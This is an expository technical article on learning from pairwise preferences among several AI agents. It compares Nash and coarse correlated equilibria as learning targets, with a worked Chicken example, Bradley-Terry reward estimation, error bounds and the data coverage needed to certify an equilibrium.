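# Nash and coarse correlated equilibria as targets for learning from preferences among several AI agents

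## The two equilibria and the learning problem

Preference-based learning trains an AI agent without a numerical reward. People, or software acting on their behalf, compare two outcomes and record which they prefer, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that does well according to those records. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard step in training large language models. With a single agent, the comparisons carry information about how good each outcome is, and the learner looks for the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) with the best expected outcome. If several policies tie for best, it makes no difference which one the learner finds.

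This picture no longer holds when several agents share an environment and their preferences differ. Suppose two driverless cars meet at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each prefers crossing first to waiting, and waiting to crashing. Whether one car should drive on depends on what the other does, and no joint behaviour is best for both. The preferences define a game, and someone has to decide what counts as a solution before anyone can learn it.

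Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) opened the study of this problem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner must find a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently and none gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) start from the same target in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, then relax it to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents.

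A designer can maximise the agents' total reward instead of seeking an equilibrium if one owner runs all the agents and can make them follow the chosen joint policy. If the agents have separate owners, or if each keeps learning for itself, a joint policy lasts only as long as no agent gains by deviating from it.

### Markov games and joint policies

The usual model of agents acting over several steps is the Markov game, which has $n$ agents and runs for $H$ steps. At step $h$, all agents observe a state $s$, and each agent $i$ simultaneously chooses an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine each agent's reward $R_{i,h}(s,a)$ and the probabilities of the next state. The game is "general-sum", meaning that the agents' rewards need not be related. A Markov game with one agent is the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, and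 one with a single state and a single step is the payoff-matrix game found in game theory textbooks.

A joint policy $\pi$ fixes how all the agents act. Its value to agent $i$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect from the initial state:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

In preference learning, nobody observes the rewards in this sum. The data consist of pairs of trajectories, where a trajectory is a record of the states and joint actions in one run of the game. Each pair has one binary label per agent indicating which trajectory that agent prefers, and these labels can differ between agents.

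Joint policies come in two kinds, and most of what separates the two equilibria follows from this. Under a product policy each agent draws its action on its own, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{i,h}(a_i \mid s).$$

A correlated policy does not require agents to randomize independently. In *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, Song, Mei and Bai (2021) let the policy depend at each step on a random draw $\omega$, the history of play and the current state, and it may return any distribution over joint actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the difference in programming terms as $n$ calls to a random number generator for a product policy and one for a correlated policy. A product policy is the special case of a correlated policy in which the agents randomize independently,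 without using a shared draw.

### Nash equilibrium, coarse correlated equilibrium and the gap

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the behaviour of everyone except agent $i$, and $V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}$ for what agent $i$ earns if it switches to a policy $\pi_i'$ while the others carry on as before. A product policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

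A correlated policy is a CCE if it satisfies the same inequality, but the left-hand side now describes a different situation. When agent $i$ deviates from a correlated policy, the others keep following the signal and stay coordinated among themselves. Agent $i$ gives up the signal, so its new policy may still react to states and past actions but must be independent of the others' shared randomness, as *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) spells out. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the idea to work by Moulin and Vial in the 1970s and describe it as an offer made in advance, in which each agent either commits to the device that draws the joint action or picks an action by itself.

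Between the two lies the older correlated equilibrium. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games*, picture a trusted coordinator who draws a joint action and sends each agent only its own part. In a correlated equilibrium no agent gains by departing from its recommendation even after seeing it. This is harder to satisfy than the CCE condition, because an agent that has seen its recommendation can still ignore it and play what it would have committed to beforehand. A Nash equilibrium passes the harder test automatically: where the agents randomise independently, an agent's own recommendation contains no news about the others. Hence

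$$\{\text{Nash equilibria}\} \subseteq \{\text{correlated equilibria}\} \subseteq \{\text{CCEs}\}.$$

With one agent there are no others to coordinate with or respond to, and all three sets shrink to the optimal policies.

A learner working from data will hardly ever hit an equilibrium exactly, so it needs a measure of how far off it is. Zhang and colleagues use the gap, which adds up over the agents the most that each could gain by deviating alone:

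$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi}\right).$$

For a product policy, this is the Nash gap. No term can be negative, since an agent can always "deviate" to the policy it already has, and the gap is zero exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Nika and colleagues use the same name and notation for correlated policies, where it becomes the CCE gap. The formula needs some care in that case, and the reason is easiest to see in an example.

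### A worked example: Chicken

The example of the two cars on the bridge is a version of Chicken. The payoffs below are from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual yielding has the highest total, 12, but it is not stable. Each agent could earn 7 instead of 6 by daring, so the Nash gap is 2. If exactly one agent dares, neither gains by changing, because the daring agent would drop from 7 to 6 and the yielding agent from 2 to 0. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Each has a total of 9, split very unevenly, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favour either one.

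The third Nash equilibrium is mixed. Suppose agent 2 dares with probability $q$. Agent 1 then earns, on average, $6(1-q) + 2q = 6 - 4q$ by yielding and $7(1-q) = 7 - 7q$ by daring. It will randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which happens at $q = 1/3$. The same calculation for agent 2 shows that agent 1 also dares with probability $1/3$. Each agent earns $14/3$ on average, or about 4.67. The split is fair, but because the agents randomise separately, they both dare, and crash, one time in nine.

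A shared signal removes the crashes. Garrido-Merchán works through the correlated policy that puts weight 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each of the outcomes in which one agent dares. Each agent earns

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 7 = 5.25.$$

Agent 1 could also commit to an action before it hears the signal. Agent 2 would still yield three quarters of the time, so committing to dare would earn agent 1 $\tfrac34 \cdot 7 = 5.25$, the same as following the signal. Committing to yield would earn it $\tfrac34 \cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 5$. Agent 1 gains from neither commitment, nor does agent 2, so the policy is a CCE. Its total of 10.5 is the highest that any correlated equilibrium of this game can reach, as Garrido-Merchán confirmed with a linear program. Aumann's example gave weight 1/3 to each of the three outcomes without a crash, which earns each agent 5. Both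 policies give the agents more than they could get by taking turns among the Nash equilibria.

| Joint policy | Both yield | Only agent 1 dares | Only agent 2 dares | Both dare | Payoffs | Nash | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6, 6 | no | no |
| Agent 1 always dares, agent 2 yields | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7, 2 | yes | yes |
| Each dares with probability 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 14/3, 14/3 | yes | yes |
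| Coin toss over who dares | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5, 4.5 | no | yes |
| Aumann's signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5, 5 | no | yes |
| Signal with the highest total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 | no | yes |

Coarse and ordinary correlated equilibria coincide in Chicken because each agent has only two actions. An agent that commits to dare changes its behavior only when the signal would have told it to yield, so the coarse condition reduces to the ordinary one. With three actions, the two can differ. Forges and Ray reproduce a three-by-three game whose only correlated equilibrium gives each agent 3, while a CCE that puts equal probability on the three diagonal outcomes gives each agent 4. No agent gains by committing to a fixed action in advance, since the best one earns only 8/3, but an agent that saw its recommendation before acting would sometimes gain by deviating.

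In the row for Aumann's signal, each term of the CCE gap formula is $-1/3$, because an agent that leaves the signal earns 14/3 whatever it commits to, compared with 5 if it follows the signal. When the terms are summed, negative ones can hide another agent's incentive to deviate. Suppose the weights are 0.4 on both yielding, 0.45 on agent 1 alone daring and 0.15 on agent 2 alone daring. Agent 1 earns 5.85 and could get 5.95 by committing to dare, so this is not a CCE. Agent 2 earns 4.35 and would get at most 4.2 by deviating. The sum is $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$, which is below the gap of zero that should indicate an exact CCE. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the largest term instead of the sum. Counting negative terms as zero also works, and it fits the idea of "the most an agent could gain", since an agent can always stay put.

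### Linear and nonlinear conditions

The CCE conditions have a simple form once one treats the weights on the joint actions as the unknowns. In a one-step game with payoffs $u_i(a)$, a distribution $p$ over joint actions is a CCE if

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr] \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } a_i' \in A_i.$$

The payoffs are fixed numbers and no weight $p(a)$ is multiplied by another, so the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, one for each action of each agent. With three agents and ten actions each, there are 30 inequalities in 1,000 unknown weights.

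In Chicken there are four. Let $p_{YD}$ be the weight on agent 1 yielding while agent 2 dares, and so on. Agent 1 earns $6p_{YY} + 2p_{YD} + 7p_{DY}$ by following the signal and $7(p_{YY} + p_{DY})$ by committing to dare. The first is at least as large as the second when $p_{YY} \le 2p_{YD}$. The other three commitments work the same way, and the full list is

$$p_{YY} \le 2p_{YD}, \quad p_{YY} \le 2p_{DY}, \quad 2p_{DD} \le p_{DY}, \quad 2p_{DD} \le p_{YD}.$$

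The signal cannot recommend mutual yielding too often relative to the outcomes in which one agent dares, because an agent would then gain by daring. It also cannot recommend a crash too often, because an agent would then gain by yielding.

A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy the same four inequalities and be a product policy as well. For two agents with two actions, independence amounts to the equation

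$$p_{YY}\,p_{DD} = p_{YD}\,p_{DY},$$

and here the unknowns multiply each other. One could write the problem in terms of each agent's own probabilities instead, but the products come back, because agent 1's expected payoff then contains its own probabilities times agent 2's. With more agents the products get longer.

The CCEs form a convex set because they are defined by linear inequalities, so any average of two CCEs is also a CCE. The Nash equilibria are only the points where this set meets the curved surface of product distributions, so an average of two of them may not be a Nash equilibrium. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) illustrates this with a traffic-light version of Chicken in which each driver loses 99 in a crash. The correlated equilibria, which with two actions are also the CCEs, fill a solid with five corners, and three of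 those corners are the Nash equilibria. A product distribution must satisfy $p_{YD}\,p_{DY} = p_{YY}\,p_{DD}$, but a coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives $1/4$ on the left and $0$ on the right, so it is a CCE but not a Nash equilibrium. According to *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026), this is the normal case, because the average of two different Nash equilibria is a product distribution only if they differ in a single agent's behaviour. Much of the difference in how hard the two targets are to compute comes from the fact that the CCEs form a convex set and the Nash equilibria generally do not.

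Longer games need one more step, because the policy at one step affects which states come up later, and the value is therefore not linear in the policy as a whole. The standard remedy is to work backwards from the end. At state $s$ and step $h$, with the later values $V_{i,h+1}$ already filled in, the agents face a one-step game with payoffs

$$u_i(a) = R_{i,h}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{i,h+1}(s') \mid s, a\right],$$

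where $s'$ is the next state. This is the stage game at $s$ and $h$. Its CCE conditions are linear again, and its Nash conditions are not.

### From comparisons to a joint policy

All of these conditions use numerical payoffs, but a comparison on its face gives only an order. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, examines what the order alone determines. The agents' preferences over joint actions are enough to specify a game and its pure Nash equilibria, which depend only on which action each agent prefers given what the others do. A CCE also depends on the sizes of gains and losses, because it averages gains in some situations against losses in others.

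In Chicken, for example, raising the payoff for daring against a yielding opponent from 7 to 9 changes no preferences and leaves the two pure equilibria in place. But the signal with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 now gives each agent 5.75, while committing to dare would give 6.75, so the signal is no longer a CCE. The mixed Nash equilibrium has the same weakness, since it moves from daring one time in three to three times in five. The coin toss between the pure equilibria is still a CCE. Barakat proves that the same pattern holds in games with continuous, bounded action sets, where the distributions that remain CCEs under every set of payoffs consistent with the same preferences are exactly those that put all their weight on pure Nash equilibria.

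A learner that needs more than this must infer the size of payoff differences from the comparisons, usually by assuming that larger differences produce more consistent preferences, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons and can neither collect more nor try out a policy. It estimates each agent's rewards from that agent's labels, then uses those rewards and the recorded transitions to estimate what each joint action is worth to each agent at each state and step. Nika and colleagues deliberately bias these estimates, low for the joint policy under consideration and high for the best deviation from it, so that with high probability the estimated gap is no smaller than the true one. The learner then looks for a joint policy with a small estimated gap, searching among product policies for a Nash equilibrium or correlated policies for a CCE,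 and the agents run the policy it finds.

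## Turning comparisons into payoffs

For each pair of trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ in the dataset, agent $i$'s label $y_i$ is $1$ if the agent prefers $\tau$ and $-1$ if it prefers $\tau'$. A driverless car's label can depend as much on how another car drove as on its own driving. Zhang and colleagues draw both trajectories from a single behaviour policy, the joint policy that the agents followed during data collection. Nika and colleagues allow a different behaviour policy for each trajectory in the pair.

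The learner has to keep each agent's preference labels separate. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal groups of people and three alternatives. One group values A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling their comparisons produces a 50–50 split on every pair, so no reward fitted to the pooled data can single out B as the compromise. These groups share one policy instead of playing a game, but pooling would be at least as bad in a game, because two agents with opposed interests would look like one indifferent agent.

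### The Bradley-Terry model and its estimate

Write $R_i(\tau) = \sum_h R_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)$ for agent $i$'s total reward over a trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid \tau, \tau') = \sigma\bigl(R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

When two trajectories have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Comparisons can therefore reveal the size of a payoff difference as well as its direction. In Chicken, raising the payoff for daring against a yielding opponent from 7 to 9 would increase the share of labels in which agent 1 prefers daring alone to mutual yielding from 73% to 95%.

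To estimate rewards from a limited number of labels, Zhang and colleagues assume that they are linear in known features: $R_{i,h}(s,a) = \langle \psi(s,a), \theta_{i,h} \rangle$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the state and joint action, and $\theta_{i,h}$ holds the unknown weights. In a small one-step game there can be one feature per joint action, and the weights are then simply the payoffs. Stacking the $H$ steps gives each agent $D = Hd$ weights. If $x_k = \psi(\tau_k) - \psi(\tau_k')$ is the difference in stacked features for the $k$-th of $N$ pairs, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

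$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\bigl(y_{i,k}\,\langle \theta, x_k\rangle\bigr).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, run once per agent with the same $x_k$ and that agent's own labels. It assumes that every label is sampled from the model and none is falsified, an assumption Nika and colleagues do not make.

The estimate needs an error bar. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved one for a single agent, and it applies to each agent's regression in turn. With $\Sigma = \frac1N \sum_k x_k x_k^\top$ and $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \eta$:

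$$\|\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le \rho, \qquad \rho = C\sqrt{\frac{D + \log(1/\eta)}{\kappa^2 N} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and $\lambda > 0$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is the confidence set. It is narrow in directions where the data contain many feature differences and wide where they contain few. The lowest and highest rewards in the set for a given state and joint action are the pessimistic and optimistic estimates, roughly

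$$\langle \psi, \hat\theta_i \rangle \mp \rho\,\|\psi\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

Ignoring the error bar can hurt performance even with one agent. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how large the dataset is, while the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

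The constant $\kappa$ is the slope of the logistic curve near the largest rewards that the model allows, and it can be very small. The better trajectory wins 99.97% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 8 and 99.995% when they differ by 10, so it takes very many labels to tell the two differences apart. The slope is about 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Since $\kappa^2$ multiplies $N$, doubling the range from 5 to 10 raises the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee more than 20,000-fold. This is a worst case, but long trajectories come closer to it because their total rewards can differ by more. Zhang and colleagues print the bound with $\lambda$ in place of this slope, which hides how quickly the required number of comparisons grows with the range.

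### What the labels identify

When the data leave the reward ambiguous, whether this does any harm depends on what the learner will use the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that would generate the same data lead to the same result. Here the result is the set of equilibria.

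Adding a constant to one agent's total reward raises $R_i(\tau)$ and $R_i(\tau')$ equally, so the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and cannot be learned from any amount of comparison data. It also raises both sides of the agent's equilibrium condition equally, so neither equilibrium set changes. The constant can still widen the error bars unnecessarily, because a learner that takes a low estimate for one policy and a high estimate for another would use the constant's lowest value in the first and its highest in the second. Zhu and colleagues handle this by fixing the weights to sum to zero and measuring features relative to a reference vector, such as the most common one in the data.

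The scale of the rewards is identifiable only if the noise level is known, because a very consistent labeller produces the same data for agent 1 as a less consistent labeller would if the agent's rewards were larger. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a positive number leaves its equilibrium conditions unchanged but gives that agent more weight in the gap. Noiseless labels give only an order, and the likelihood keeps increasing as the fitted rewards grow, up to the limit $B$. Learning from such labels can fail even with one agent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small decision problems in which a reward fits every noiseless label but has the wrong optimal policy.

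A term that depends only on the other agents' actions behaves differently, because it does show up in the labels. Suppose agent 1 in Chicken receives an extra 5 whenever agent 2 dares:

| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Agent 1 dares | 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Agent 1 now prefers mutual yielding to yielding alone in only 27% of comparisons, down from 98%. But switching from yielding to daring still gains it 1 if agent 2 yields and loses it 2 if agent 2 dares. When agent 1 deviates, agent 2's action stays the same, so the extra 5 appears on both sides of every equilibrium condition, whether agent 2 randomises independently or follows a shared signal. The three Nash equilibria and all the CCEs are therefore unchanged. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, call two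 games related in this way strategically equivalent, and *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (2014) treats the invariance as a basic requirement on any solution concept.

A designer who wants a particular equilibrium does need the extra term. In the original game, the CCE with the highest total reward was the signal that put weight 1/2 on mutual yielding, and its total was 10.5. With the extra 5, the best CCE has agent 1 always yield and agent 2 always dare, for a total of 14. Choosing by total reward also depends on the relative scales of the agents' rewards, which comparisons cannot determine unless the designer knows each agent's noise level.

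The cancellation is exact in a one-step game. It can fail over several steps, because an agent's early action can affect which states come up and therefore what the others do later. If agent 1 gets an extra 5 whenever agent 2 dares, and can steer the game towards a state where agent 2 usually dares, it has a reason to do so, and the equilibria can change.

### How payoff error reaches the equilibrium

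Suppose the learner has estimated every payoff in a one-step game to within $\delta$, so that $|\hat u_i(a) - u_i(a)| \le \delta$ for every agent and joint action. Take any distribution $p$ over joint actions and any fixed action $a_i'$ to which agent $i$ might switch. Its gain is

$$g_i(p, a_i') = \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a).$$

Each sum is an average of payoffs, so replacing $u_i$ with $\hat u_i$ changes it by at most $\delta$. The difference between the two sums therefore changes by at most $2\delta$, and so does the largest gain over all $a_i'$. The gap is the sum of these largest gains over the $n$ agents, so it changes by at most $2n\delta$. The derivation does not depend on the form of $p$, so the same bound holds for product and correlated policies.

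An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no agent can gain more than $2\delta$ by deviating. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games known only through samples or simulation, states that every Nash equilibrium of the true game is a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the estimated game, and that every $2\delta$-equilibrium of the estimated game is a $4\delta$-equilibrium of the true one. The same argument works for CCEs.

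The bound limits how much an agent can gain by deviating, but it does not guarantee that the estimated equilibria resemble the true ones. Small changes in payoffs can create or remove equilibria (*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, 2019). In Chicken, with errors of up to 0.6, the learner could estimate mutual yielding at 6.6 and daring against a yielding opponent at 6.4. Mutual yielding would then look like a Nash equilibrium, although each agent could actually gain 1 by daring, which is within the bound of $2\delta = 1.2$.

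In a Markov game, the same reasoning applies to the values of whole policies. If every step reward is accurate to within $\delta$ and the transition probabilities are known, total rewards are accurate to within $H\delta$ and deviation gains to within $2H\delta$. Errors in the transition probabilities add to these errors, again for both Nash and coarse correlated equilibria.

When the estimated payoffs are uniformly accurate, the choice between Nash and CCE doesn't affect the estimation step. However, uniform accuracy is hard to get from a fixed dataset, and without it, what the learner can do depends on which joint policies the comparisons cover.

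### Spreading the reward over the steps

A label on a trajectory depends only on the total reward. Two reward models therefore fit the labels equally well if their totals agree on every trajectory, even if one gives 1 at each of ten steps and the other gives 10 at the last step. They also have the same equilibria, since policy values depend on expected totals. But most reinforcement learning algorithms learn poorly from a reward that arrives all at once, because they get little indication of which earlier actions led to it.

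Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks trained on the likelihood alone tended to produce this kind of sparse, spiky reward. They also note that a network can reward incidental habits. For example, expert teams often open with a fixed routine, which a network can recognise and reward without learning what made the experts' trajectories better.

Their remedy adds a penalty for differences between the rewards at adjacent steps:

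$$\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\bigl\|r(s_h,a_h) - r(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\bigr\|^2\right].$$

Dividing by the variance of the learned reward keeps the strength $\alpha$ comparable between models with large and small rewards. In the ten-step example, the evenly spread reward incurs no penalty, while the reward of 10 at the last step gives a squared difference of 100.

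They tested this on four simulated tasks, with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model instead of from people. Smoothing improved the average return from −22.21 to −20.82 on Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and from −21.86 to −18.89 on Reference, where each agent must tell another where to go. It made almost no difference in the cooking game Overcooked (240 without smoothing, 238.89 with it). On Tag, where a group of predators chases a prey, the return fell from 30.77 to 28.88. Tag's true reward comes only when a predator catches the prey, so smoothing may distort the learned reward there.

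The gains on Spread and Reference probably don't come from a better fit to the labels. At the default strength of $\alpha = 1$, the prediction loss was higher than with no smoothing (0.361 against 0.350 on Spread, and 0.393 against 0.358 on Reference), although a much weaker penalty of 0.001 lowered it slightly. The agents in these experiments trained on the sum of their learned rewards, so the returns measure how well they worked as a team and are weak evidence of how close they were to an equilibrium.

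### Learning policies directly from comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that estimating rewards before computing a policy lets developers test the reward model on its own and train the policy on unlabelled episodes. With several agents, developers can also wait until after estimating the payoffs to choose between Nash equilibria and CCEs, because algorithms for either can use the same estimates.

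*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) argues that the two-phase approach needs large preference datasets and that a mismatch between the phases can degrade the policy. Its method therefore skips the explicit reward model. The method applies to cooperative games, in which all agents share one reward $r$ and each pair of trajectories has a single label.

O-MAPL learns a soft Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the long-run value of joint action $a$ in state $s$ when the team goes on to act well without straying too far from the behaviour policy $\mu$. The corresponding value of a state is

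$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the team must stay close to $\mu$. Each soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward,

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

with $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards. Bui and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and maximise over $Q$ directly. A regulariser keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit.

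A table of $Q$ over all joint actions would be far too large, so the method represents $Q$ as a weighted sum of local functions, one per agent, each depending on that agent's own observation and action. The weights are non-negative and come from a mixing network that takes all the agents' observations as input. A linear sum provably makes the likelihood concave in the local functions and in the mixing weights, a property that is lost with a two-layer mixing network. Each agent then learns its policy by imitating the actions in the dataset, with more weight on joint actions for which $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is high. The agents can run the resulting product policy without communicating.

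Because the agents share a reward, there is no need to choose between Nash equilibria and CCEs as the target. The joint policy with the highest expected reward is a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy, and so it is also a CCE. A shared signal cannot improve on it, because a random mixture of joint policies is never better than the best policy in the mixture. Training each agent to imitate the data independently can still fail. For example, if two agents in the data both go left half the time and both go right the other half, and the two outcomes are equally good, each agent learns to go left half the time. They then end up on different sides in half of all runs.

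The tests covered 19 StarCraft battle scenarios and three simulated robots whose joints different agents control. Since no human-labelled preference data existed for such tasks, Bui and colleagues labelled the trajectory from the higher-quality dataset in each pair as preferred. For StarCraft, they also generated labels by having GPT-4o compare descriptions of the two trajectories. They used 2,000 trajectory pairs for each StarCraft scenario and 1,000 for each robot.

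| Task and labels | Two-phase method | Direct, equal weights | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft "corridor", rule | 49.0% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| StarCraft Protoss 20 v 20, rule | 38.7% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| StarCraft Protoss 20 v 20, GPT-4o | 51.8% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Hopper robot (return), rule | 890.0 | 846.6 | 1114.4 |
| Ant robot (return), rule | 1334.1 | 1376.1 | 1406.4 |

With rule-based labels, O-MAPL had the highest win rate in 16 of the 19 StarCraft scenarios and tied for the highest in one. With GPT-4o's labels, it led in 17 and tied in one. It also had the highest return on all three robots. O-MAPL beat the two-phase method everywhere. A simpler direct method, which adds up the local functions with equal weights, also beat the two-phase method in nearly every StarCraft scenario, so most of O-MAPL's advantage in StarCraft seems to come from skipping the reward model. The mixing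 network seems to add a few points, which is small compared with the reported spread in win rates, often more than 20 points.

Bui and colleagues say that settings with competing interests would need different methods, and the formula linking $Q$ to $r$ shows why. The formula assumes that $Q$ alone determines the team's future behaviour. If each agent had its own reward, the long-run value of an action to agent $i$ would also depend on what the others did later, and therefore on which equilibrium they were playing. Anyone using a direct method would have to choose a target before interpreting any labels. The rule-based labels would be another obstacle, because they contain no noise that depends on the size of a reward difference, and a CCE generally depends on such sizes.

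### Preferences that no reward fits

Everything so far assumes that a reward exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can only represent transitive preferences, meaning that an agent that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. Suppose instead that the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of comparisons. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it is fitted to. A learner using these rewards would treat the agent as indifferent and could assign it almost any behaviour in an equilibrium.

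The problem lies in how a single agent ranks outcomes. The actions in rock-paper-scissors form a cycle, but each agent still ranks winning above drawing and drawing above losing, so ordinary rewards can describe the game.

For cyclic preferences, Zhong and colleagues estimate the probability that each alternative beats each of the others, without fitting a reward. They then look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over alternatives that wins at least half the time against any single alternative. In the 70% cycle, the lottery picks A, B and C with probability one third each. Their method selects one collective policy for several groups, so it does not directly supply the payoffs that a Markov game needs. The Nash and CCE conditions compare expected rewards, so without rewards the learner has to define the game by the win probabilities.

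## Which comparisons the data must contain

A one-step game with five agents and ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions, and few datasets will contain enough comparisons to estimate the payoffs of all of them. With a single agent, it is enough for the comparisons to cover the best policy well, because a learner that relies on pessimistic estimates avoids policies whose value is uncertain and will find one nearly as good as the best. In a game, covering the equilibrium is not enough. To know that a joint policy is an equilibrium, the learner has to know what each agent would get by deviating from it alone, and trajectories in which every agent follows the equilibrium contain no information about that.

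### Three kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues quantify how uncertain a learner remains about a joint policy, given a dataset $D$. They build two matrices from the features:

$$M^r = \lambda I + \sum_k x_k x_k^\top, \qquad M^P_h = \lambda I + \sum_k \left[\psi_{h,k}\,\psi_{h,k}^\top + \psi'_{h,k}\,\psi_{h,k}'^{\top}\right].$$

Here $x_k$ is again the difference in stacked features between the two trajectories of pair $k$, while $\psi_{h,k}$ and $\psi'_{h,k}$ are the features of the state and joint action at step $h$ in each of them. Apart from scaling, the first matrix is the one behind the error bars on the rewards. The second plays the same role for the transitions and is large in directions that the trajectories visited often. The uncertainty about a policy $\pi$ is then

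$$U_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\bar\psi_h(s_h,a_h)\|_{(M^r)^{-1}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\psi(s_h,a_h)\|_{(M^P_h)^{-1}}\right],$$

where $\bar\psi_h$ puts the features in the block for step $h$ and zeros everywhere else. The three kinds of coverage differ in the policies for which this number has to be small. In the table, $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, and the last column counts joint actions for five agents with ten actions each when $\pi^*$ is deterministic.

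| Coverage | What must be small | Joint actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | 1 |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | 46 |
| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_D(\pi)$ | 100,000 |

The 46 are the equilibrium and nine alternatives for each of the five agents. In a Markov game, the data must also cover any states that the agents reach only after a deviation.

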